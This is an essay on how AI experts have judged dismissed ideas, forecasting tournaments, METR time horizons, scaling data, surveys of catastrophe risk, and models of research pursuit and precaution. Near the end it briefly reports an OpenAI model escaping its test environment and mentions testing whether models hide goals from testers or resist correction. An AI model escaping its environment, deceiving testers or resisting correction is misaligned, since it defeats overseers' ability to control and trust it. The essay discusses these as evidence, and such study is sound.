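Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the longest-running of these projects, in 1984 to give computers common sense. Its staff entered facts and rules in a formal language, such as that people have mothers or that a dead person doesn't buy things, and a reasoning program drew conclusions from them. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. The collection grew to tens of millions of statements over the following decades, but Cyc never learned by itself on the scale he had hoped.

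Many AI researchers came to regard Cyc as a failure, although nobody excluded it. A group of American technology companies paid for its first decade, and government agencies and businesses supported it afterwards. The company that develops it has found commercial uses for it, but none of the leading AI systems of 2026 is built on it. Language models now answer the sort of everyday questions Cyc was meant to handle, and they do so without hand-written rules. Lenat and Gary Marcus argued in 2023, shortly before Lenat died, that language models still needed explicit reasoning like Cyc's to be trustworthy. If future systems combine the two, the idea of explicit reasoning will have survived, though probably not the practice of entering common sense by hand.

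The treatment of hierarchical temporal memory resembles the exclusion of neural networks much more closely. In 2004 Jeff Hawkins, who had made a fortune from handheld computers, proposed that the whole outer layer of the brain runs one learning method, which stores sequences and constantly predicts what will come next. He founded a company, Numenta, to copy that method in software. Like the supporters of neural networks, he pointed to the brain as proof that his approach could work. Most machine learning researchers ignored the approach, partly because Numenta seldom reported results on the tests they used.

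Numenta had some success with software that spots unusual events in data streams, and later moved on to a different theory of the brain. In 2026 hierarchical temporal memory remains a niche method. Hawkins was arguably right about the importance of prediction, since language models also learn by predicting what comes next, but they use backpropagation rather than the mechanism he took from the brain. Anyone who trusted the argument from the brain because it had worked for neural networks would have been just as confident about Numenta.

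The pioneers who were right about neural networks have also had ideas that didn't catch on. Geoffrey Hinton long disliked the way convolutional networks discard information about exactly where things are in a picture. In 2017 he and two colleagues at Google published an alternative, capsule networks. A capsule is a small group of units whose output represents whether part of an object is present and its position, size and angle. Each capsule for a part, such as a nose, predicts where the whole face should be. If the predictions from the nose, mouth and eye capsules match, the network identifies a face. This should help it recognise objects from new angles and avoid mistaking an image with the mouth above the eyes for a normal face.

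Hinton's capsule networks had a better start than almost any other new idea. NIPS accepted the paper, the press covered it, and hundreds of researchers tried to build on it. Capsule networks worked very well on handwritten digits but never became competitive on large collections of photographs, and they ran slowly on the chips that suit ordinary networks. Computer vision in 2026 still relies on convolutional networks and transformers. Intolerance can't explain this outcome, because researchers were eager for Hinton to be right.

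In 2022 Hinton proposed replacing backpropagation with the forward-forward algorithm. A network sees both real and fake examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fakes, so no error has to travel backwards. Hinton reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several small problems. The leading models still use backpropagation. They also don't use the Boltzmann machine, which he helped invent in the 1980s and which earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

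This list has the same flaw as Gans and Shepherd's, because its examples were chosen with their outcomes already known. Cyc and capsule networks show only that serious ideas with able supporters can fail to catch on, just as AlexNet shows that they can succeed. Estimating how often such ideas succeed would require a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the topics of every NIPS workshop in 2000, and judging each topic by a fixed standard on a fixed date.

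They would also have to decide what counts as one idea. "Neural networks" could count as a single success, or as a family in which convolutional networks succeeded and Boltzmann machines mostly didn't. The date of the judgment matters just as much, since a historian working in 2005 would have listed neural networks among the failures. A supporter of Cyc can point out that more than fifty years passed between the first single-layer networks and AlexNet, and Cyc is only 42 years old. That is a reason not to call Cyc refuted, but the same could be said of any idea that hasn't worked yet. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports, however, that the longer a paper has gone almost entirely uncited, the less likely anyone is ever to take it up.

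## Forecasts and surveys: how often AI experts have been wrong, and in which direction

People usually cite the exclusion of neural networks to suggest that AI experts are too pessimistic. Forecasts with dates are a better test of this than memories of rejected papers, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. AI experts were far too optimistic in the 1960s and have often been too pessimistic in the 2020s, though they are still too optimistic on some questions.

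### Forecasts that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of symbolic AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

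The chess forecast came true thirty years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, though it is debatable whether that theorem was important enough to count. The broader forecasts failed.

These examples are famous because they failed, so they have the same selection problem as the exclusion story. In a more systematic study in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made, and the experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts.

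The minority who had been right about neural networks made the same kind of mistake. Gary Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, opens with Geoffrey Hinton telling a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, deep learning hadn't replaced a single radiologist. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. A medical student who deferred to Hinton because he had been right about neural networks would have been misled about the demand for radiologists.

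Sam Altman made a similar admission in 2026. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he told a podcaster, according to Gizmodo. He blamed economic inertia, because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He was talking about how quickly people adopt AI, and his record on what AI can do is better. In 2021 he wrote that computers would read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. In 2022 Marcus said this echoed the hype about IBM's Watson, but language models now do both.

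Hinton and Altman both expected hospitals and businesses to change about as fast as the technology. The social barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe explain Hinton's and Altman's mistakes better than general optimism about AI does.

### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence of recent pessimism comes from a forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. Four of them concerned tests of AI, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned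 to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

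Both groups were too pessimistic, but the specialists were much less so. This counts against using the exclusion story to argue that outsiders should overrule the experts, because the outsiders here did worse despite excellent general forecasting records. However, the specialists may not have been typical of their field, since people who agree to spend months on threats to humanity probably take AI more seriously than the average researcher does.

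It is hard to say how much better the specialists did, because the same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four outcomes, which makes them closer to a single observation. If the outcomes were independent, one could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the specialists would have given these results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. On the Olympiad question alone, the ratio is less than 4.

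The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited that rule because they were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Still, the result gives some support to Gwern's preference for measured trends over eminent people's hunches.

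### What Marcus predicted

Marcus published his essay in Nautilus three months before the tournament began, and some of its claims are specific enough to check. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus concluded that the model couldn't reason about the most basic everyday events or combine information from simple web searches.

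Marcus was right about GPT-3. He also thought that scaling had started to falter on reasoning, common sense and truthfulness, and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He was badly wrong about reasoning. Forty months later, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. AI assistants now routinely search the web and combine the results. He was closer to the truth about reliability, since today's models still confidently state falsehoods.

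He also cited a contest based on NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new maze each time. A program built on symbolic AI had beaten the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one. That result was real, but it didn't predict how the two approaches would do on other tasks.

Marcus has since described the essay's main claim more narrowly, telling Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling wouldn't produce artificial general intelligence. In *Two years later* he wrote that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns". The narrower claim is unresolved and hard to refute, because until somebody builds a general intelligence, critics can say that scaling hasn't produced one and advocates can say that it needs to go further. His examples of what models couldn't do were easier to refute, and most of them no longer hold.

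### AI at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the difficulty of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

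The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's tasks are self-contained, so 27 hours is how long a capable newcomer would need. Someone who already knew the project might need much less. Most of the human times for the new tasks are also estimates.

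AI has also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, as GeekRadar reported. Simon and Newell's prediction about theorems has now indisputably come true, 59 years after their deadline.

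AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design evaluations for its staff, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at both. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR rated one recent model "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

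The gap may be even larger in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, extrapolating METR's chart gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's data does. Faisal puts OpenAI's figure at about 16 minutes, so the extrapolation implies almost nine hours. The forecast in AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, is too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam is an author and investor, and he is comparing different kinds of task. Employees' requests often depend on knowledge of the company, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks. Still, his comparison is a reason not to treat a benchmark result as a forecast of what AI will do at work.

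Even professionals who study these trends find them hard to predict. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's November figure was 27 hours. It comes from a different set of tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but so far her original forecast looks better than the revised one.

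Cotra also calculated what several trends would have implied after a year, starting from a horizon of five hours. Doubling every seven months, the average since 2019, gives about 16 hours. The pace since 2024 gives 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone gives 54. Even a forecast that simply extends the curve therefore depends on which period it uses.

### What the new results settle about scaling

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text. Base models have been through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, but not the later training that teaches them to follow instructions or solve problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

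OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics", according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37%, and the model with the 0.76 loss gave it 47%.

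Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining is still improving. That conclusion is hard to dispute, and it counts against Marcus's suggestion that the limits were close in 2022.

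The slow period before 2026 gives the critics more support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored better, so part of the slowdown may reflect the model sizes OpenAI chose. But the people who said in 2024 that pretraining was yielding smaller gains than before had noticed a real change.

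During those years, OpenAI's models improved mainly through training after pretraining. Much of it was reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. This works best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and models have improved most in those fields.

Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the acceleration of 2026 either. On the curve that OpenAI researchers measured in 2020, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about a tenth. A fall from 0.90 to 0.744 in one year, the recent pace, would need about fifty times as much computation. The 2020 curve was for internet text, not code, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that OpenAI also found better ways to train. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

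In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate progress that came from better text prediction from progress that didn't, using models that anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, roughly half of recent progress didn't come from better text prediction.

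The modest claim about scaling, that larger models will keep getting better, has held up well. The results don't show whether scaling is enough for general intelligence, because developers also changed their methods as they scaled. Advocates and critics can still disagree about whether reinforcement learning is one more thing to scale up or one of the missing ideas.

In a survey from early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to general intelligence, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Whether later progress counts against them depends on how much of companies' work since then has used approaches that were "current" at the time.

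Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent pace, a company would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. People can only partly check this forecast, because "transformative" is vague. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

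### What AI researchers think about catastrophe

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied.

One group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%. Another group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean was 19%.

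Those two medians can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but a small change in wording doubled the median answer. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

The researchers were just as sensitive to wording when they predicted progress. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2116. The same kind of survey a year earlier had produced 2060 for the first question, thirteen years later than the new forecast. All these answers came before the results of 2025 and 2026 and may be out of date.

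Despite these problems, the survey contradicts the idea that most researchers dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, although the 85% who didn't reply may be less worried than those who did. It also doesn't support the claim that most researchers expect a catastrophe, since about two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

David Krueger has said that most researchers were unworried because they hadn't thought about the question. Severin Field tested a similar claim in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% agreed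 that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

This fits Krueger's account, but it also fits the opposite explanation, that people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it. People who know astrology's vocabulary are more likely than others to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. To tell the explanations apart, someone could teach the ideas to a random half of a group of unconcerned experts and see whether that half became more worried than the rest.

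### From capabilities to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The superforecasters had also underestimated AI's progress by more than the specialists had, but that alone doesn't show that the specialists are probably right about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants with better short-term records held different views on long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The test was not very sensitive, because the participants differed little in accuracy and only some of the 38 questions were about AI. But it gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk.

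Being wrong about AI capabilities may make little difference to an estimate of catastrophic risk. The chance of a catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. Someone who put these at 40% and 5% would estimate the risk at 2%. If recent progress persuaded them to raise the first figure to 90%, their estimate would rise only to 4.5%. But someone who had given powerful AI a 1% chance would have to raise their risk estimate ninetyfold, from 0.05% to 4.5%.

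The record on capabilities is therefore evidence mainly against people who are unworried because they think AI will remain weak. Faster progress might leave less time to make AI safe and so raise the second figure, but more capable AI might also help with that work.

The second figure is also much harder to check. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, and people who forecast test scores find out within a few years, but nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true.

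More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

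## When a dismissed idea deserves work or precaution without being believed

Discrediting the experts does little to make a dismissed idea probable, as Bayes' rule showed. But even if the idea is probably wrong, it can be sensible to work on it or, if it is a warning, to guard against the danger.

### Pursuit and acceptance

In a 1977 book, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means judging it worth working on. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) quotes another philosopher's list of what pursuit involves, including stating an idea more precisely, applying it to new areas and testing its consequences. A researcher can do all of this without thinking the idea is probable.

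Many nineteenth-century chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory without believing it. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt 1990) quotes one of them, Frankland, who refused to be a "blind believer" in atoms but planned to go on using the theory "as a useful ladder". People can also misjudge which theories are worth working on. In the 1880s the chemist van 't Hoff decided that the kinetic theory of molecules, which is now standard physics, wasn't worth working on. He compared it to an investment that barely paid the going 4% rate of interest.

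The exclusion of neural networks is best described as a failure to pursue an idea. A reviewer in 2000 who believed that support vector machines worked better on most problems was right. The mistake was to reject papers for their topic because of that belief, which made it harder to find out whether the networks could improve. A critic who makes this complaint only has to show that a minority research programme deserved more room than it got, not that anyone should have foreseen AlexNet. The complaint is easier to defend than the usual exclusion story, but it also gives a listener less reason to believe a dismissed idea, because an idea can deserve more work and still be false.

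It is harder to say how much room neural networks should have been given. Laudan proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is making faster progress at solving problems than any of its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990) criticises this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. A student who applied the rule in 2000 would probably have chosen support vector machines, but if every student had done so, nobody would have been left to work on neural networks.

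### Kitcher's argument for dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to work out the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses X-rays, and the problem remains unsolved.

He supposes that if n people use a method, their chance of finding the answer is

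p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, e is about 2.718, and k measures how quickly adding people raises the chance of success. Each added person raises it by less than the one before. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances can be added.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, and k is 0.1 for both.

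| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that somebody finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 51.9% |
| 18 | 2 | 55.5% |
| 13 | 7 | 58.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 56.9% |
| 0 | 20 | 25.9% |

The best division of chemists assigns seven to building models, even though everyone agrees that this method is half as promising as using X-rays. The first chemist to build models raises the chance of success by almost three percentage points, while the twentieth to use X-rays raises it by less than one.

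Sometimes no one should work on the weaker method. If its p were only 5%, all 20 chemists should use X-rays. But with 40 chemists, so many would be using X-rays that about eight should build models instead, even at that p. So it can make sense for a large field to work on ideas that a small one should leave alone.

Kitcher also asks why anyone would choose the less promising method. Someone who wants only to hold true beliefs should work on the most likely theory, since working on a false one tends to produce more falsehoods. Choosing the less promising method makes sense for someone who cares whether the whole community succeeds, or who wants a prize. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, a chemist may do better by joining the smaller group. In the example, two of the 20 chemists would switch for this reason, which moves the community about halfway to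 the best division and raises its chance of success from 52% to about 56%.

Having fewer rivals for a discovery is an incentive to join a small field, but reviewers who reject papers because of their topic weaken it. A student who joined such a field in 2000 couldn't count on publishing anything before making a discovery. Yoshua Bengio's students were reluctant to work on neural networks for this reason.

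Kitcher considers methods that produce little until enough people use them. A community can get stuck with its existing method unless several people switch together, for example when the head of a laboratory brings the students along. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions matter here as well as individual incentives. One example is the Canadian funding that kept Geoffrey Hinton's group together.

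Nobody knows what p and k were for neural networks in 2000, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many laboratories should have worked on them. The formula also depends on everyone knowing the odds, which researchers at the time certainly didn't. But the argument holds even if the minority is wrong. Kitcher thinks it was "no bad thing" that Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that burning things supposedly gave off, after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it. The same reasoning would have justified some work on Cyc and capsule networks, and it is consistent with Laura Gradowski's view that tolerating a fringe theory doesn't require believing it.

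### Zollman's model of giving up too early

Kitcher's chemists know the odds of success from the start, but in a model the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010, scientists have to learn the odds by trying things and can get them wrong.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains this kind of model with doctors who choose between an established drug and a new one. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors don't know which is better. Each doctor starts with a random opinion. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug currently seems better, then updates that opinion by Bayes' rule, using the results of every doctor they're in contact with. Zollman ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds and checked whether everyone had settled on the better drug.

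He compared groups in which each doctor hears from only two neighbours with groups in which everyone hears from everyone. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but they were more likely to agree on the worse drug. With such a small difference between the drugs, a batch of 1,000 patients will show the new one working less than half the time in about 46% of cases. If everyone sees a run of bad results, they may all stop using the new drug. Nobody then collects more data on it, so the mistake can last forever. When results spread slowly, a few doctors are likely to keep using the drug long enough for its results to improve.

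Zollman's historical example was the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, partly because it used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea, and it took about thirty years to recover. The discovery that bacteria do cause ulcers won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Stubbornness can protect a group, just as slow communication can. If the doctors begin with strong opinions, some will keep trying the new drug whatever they hear from the others. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs its members to disagree for a while but eventually agree.

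Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with different numbers and found that sharing less helped only on difficult problems. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it had disappeared by the time the drug worked 52.5% of the time. Among 100 doctors with the original success rates, the fully connected group found the better drug 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The sparsely connected group always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed several of Zollman's other assumptions and found that the effect of communication depends heavily on the circumstances.

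Experiments with people have also had mixed results. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two that found some evidence of a similar effect. But in an experiment by Mason and Watts, described in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), better-connected groups earned more even on complex problems.

The benefit of temporary disagreement has held up better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between exploiting a field's existing ideas and exploring new ones. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that scientists can keep exploring without ignoring each other's data. They can ask for more evidence before dropping a theory, or some of them can keep testing the one that looks worse.

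*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), which reports a newer simulation, suggests that whether scientists agree can depend on what they share. Simulated chemists chose between phlogiston and oxygen. Half observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and half observed how its weight changed. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the first group favoured phlogiston and the second favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups chose oxygen. Researchers who see different evidence can therefore disagree for a long time without anyone being foolish. In the 1990s, for example, Yann LeCun had far more training data for handwriting than most computer vision researchers had for photographs.

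As in Zollman's model, early failures discouraged people from trying neural networks. Fewer people were therefore able to notice when the networks began to work. But the drugs in his model have fixed success rates, whereas neural networks improved as computers got faster and datasets grew. To allow for such improvement, a field would have to retry an abandoned method from time to time, even if its first test had been fair.

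### Precaution against an unlikely danger

People also act on ideas they don't accept when they take precautions. Suppose a dam has a 2% chance of failing in the next ten years, and a failure would do $1 billion of damage. Repairs would cost $5 million and halve the chance. A precaution is worth paying for when

(chance without it − chance with it) × loss > cost

The $5 million repairs cut the dam's chance of failing by one percentage point. Since a failure would cause $1 billion in damage, that reduction is worth $10 million, twice what the repairs cost. An engineer can recommend them while believing that the dam will almost certainly hold without them, and the recommendation is sound even if that belief is correct.

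Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe can argue the same way, without having to convince anybody that the catastrophe is likely. The exclusion story adds very little to this argument. It may persuade a listener not to put the chance at zero, but the formula requires a specific probability and an estimate of how much the precaution would help.

One objection is that people make these numbers up. Surveyed AI researchers gave a median of 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded, and there is even less evidence about how much any particular law would reduce the risk. One can avoid some of this problem by asking how low the chance would have to be before the precaution stopped being worthwhile. For the dam, that threshold is 1%, and an engineer may be confident that the true chance is higher without knowing exactly what it is.

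For human extinction, the break-even probability is too small to be useful. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $1 million, a measure that costs $10 billion and halves the risk is worth the money whenever the chance of extinction is above one in 400,000. Nobody can tell by judgement whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. Someone who thinks it is 5% doesn't need to make that distinction, but has to defend the 5% with evidence about AI.

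Precautions also cost money and can do harm. When the American government vaccinated people against swine flu in 1976, the epidemic never came, and a small number of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness. David Krueger's proposal to get rid of advanced AI chips would cost far more than testing a model before its release, and it would also delay any medical or scientific benefits of AI. The same 5% could easily justify the testing but not the ban. It might justify both, but supporters of the ban have to show that it would work and that cheaper measures wouldn't do nearly as well.

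Precautions against AI also draw on money that could be spent on other unlikely dangers, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics. Duerr and Fischer distinguish between whether an idea is worth pursuing at all and whether it is worth more than the alternatives, and the same distinction applies to precautions. Some dangers call for opposite precautions. A critic could suggest that without advanced AI, people might fail to stop a pandemic that wipes them out, and could also put the chance of that at one in 400,000. If both numbers are guesses, calculating with them doesn't show which precaution is better.

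These objections are strongest against people who rely on the size of the loss and say little about its probability. They matter much less for inexpensive measures, or where there is direct evidence of the danger.

### Testing a method and testing a warning

Kitcher assumes that when a method delivers an answer, everybody can recognise whether it is correct. That was nearly true of image recognition by 2012, when the error counts from one ImageNet contest convinced most computer vision researchers. Testing also carried little risk, because if AlexNet had failed, the team would have lost some time and could have entered again the following year.

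However, failures were less informative than successes. Duerr and Fischer discuss experiments from which scientists expect to learn a lot whatever happens, such as the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. By contrast, a bad result from a neural network experiment in 2000 could mean either that the idea was wrong or that the computer was too slow. This is another reason the field needed people who would keep trying.

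No contest like ImageNet can settle whether a warning of AI catastrophe is right. Only the catastrophe would prove it, and nobody could then try again with better precautions. The safety of current models doesn't disprove it, since the warning is mostly about more capable ones. It is therefore unreasonable to demand a decisive demonstration before taking any precaution. But people who give the warning can't accuse sceptics of ignoring a result like AlexNet's, because there hasn't been one.

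Researchers can still test parts of the argument. They can measure whether models have the abilities needed to take control, and check whether models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, hide this from testers or resist correction. An OpenAI model's escape from its test environment is evidence of this kind, but it is far from evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

Krueger's claim that tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety is right if "safe" means certainly safe, because a model may behave differently outside the test, and its successor may be more capable. But anyone who treats tests as evidence, and becomes more worried when a model fails one, should become less worried when it passes. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance that a model will fail some test at 25%. If a failure would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 20%, a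 pass must lower it to about 6.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%.

Pursuit and precaution also need different justifications here. Studying how AI might escape control is a kind of pursuit, and Kitcher's reasoning supports paying some people to do it even if most of their colleagues think the danger is remote. Restricting what everybody else may build is a precaution, which has to be justified by the probabilities and the losses at stake. Reviewers' treatment of neural networks is a fair precedent for funding the research but a poor one for restrictions, since nobody had to stop working on support vector machines so that Hinton could work on neural networks.

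### When a past failure bears on a present dispute

An old mistake by experts is better evidence about a new dispute when the experts in both cases answer the same kind of question, get similar feedback on their answers and have similar incentives. It is also better evidence when some of them are the same people. Each condition is a matter of degree, and a dispute can meet some but not others.

The modest claim about scaling, that larger models will keep getting better, meets the first condition well. The question in 2000 was also whether a learning method would improve with more data and computing power. Feedback is much better now, because a company can measure a new model's loss as soon as training ends, while neural network researchers waited more than a decade for suitable hardware. Experts who are wrong about the next model will soon find out, so an outsider can judge them by their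 recent forecasts and hardly needs the history. The scaling hypothesis raises a different kind of question, because no agreed test would show that a model had reached general intelligence.

The incentives have changed as well. Reviewers in 2000 may have been protecting the methods they had built their careers on, but few stood to make a fortune. Today some experts work for companies whose value depends on scaling, others are raising money for alternatives, and many academics can't afford to train large models. The old mistake is most relevant to sceptics whose objection to language models, like the earlier one about convexity, couldn't be answered by any result.

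Many researchers now work on scaling, so by Kitcher's reasoning the next researcher may add more by working on something else, even if scaling is the most likely route to general intelligence. This supports LeCun's advice to graduate students.

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe meets the conditions less well. Only the step about how capable AI will become resembles the question that experts got wrong about neural networks. Experts get little feedback on the other steps, which is a good reason to distrust confident answers, reassuring or alarming, but that reason doesn't depend on neural networks having once been unpopular.

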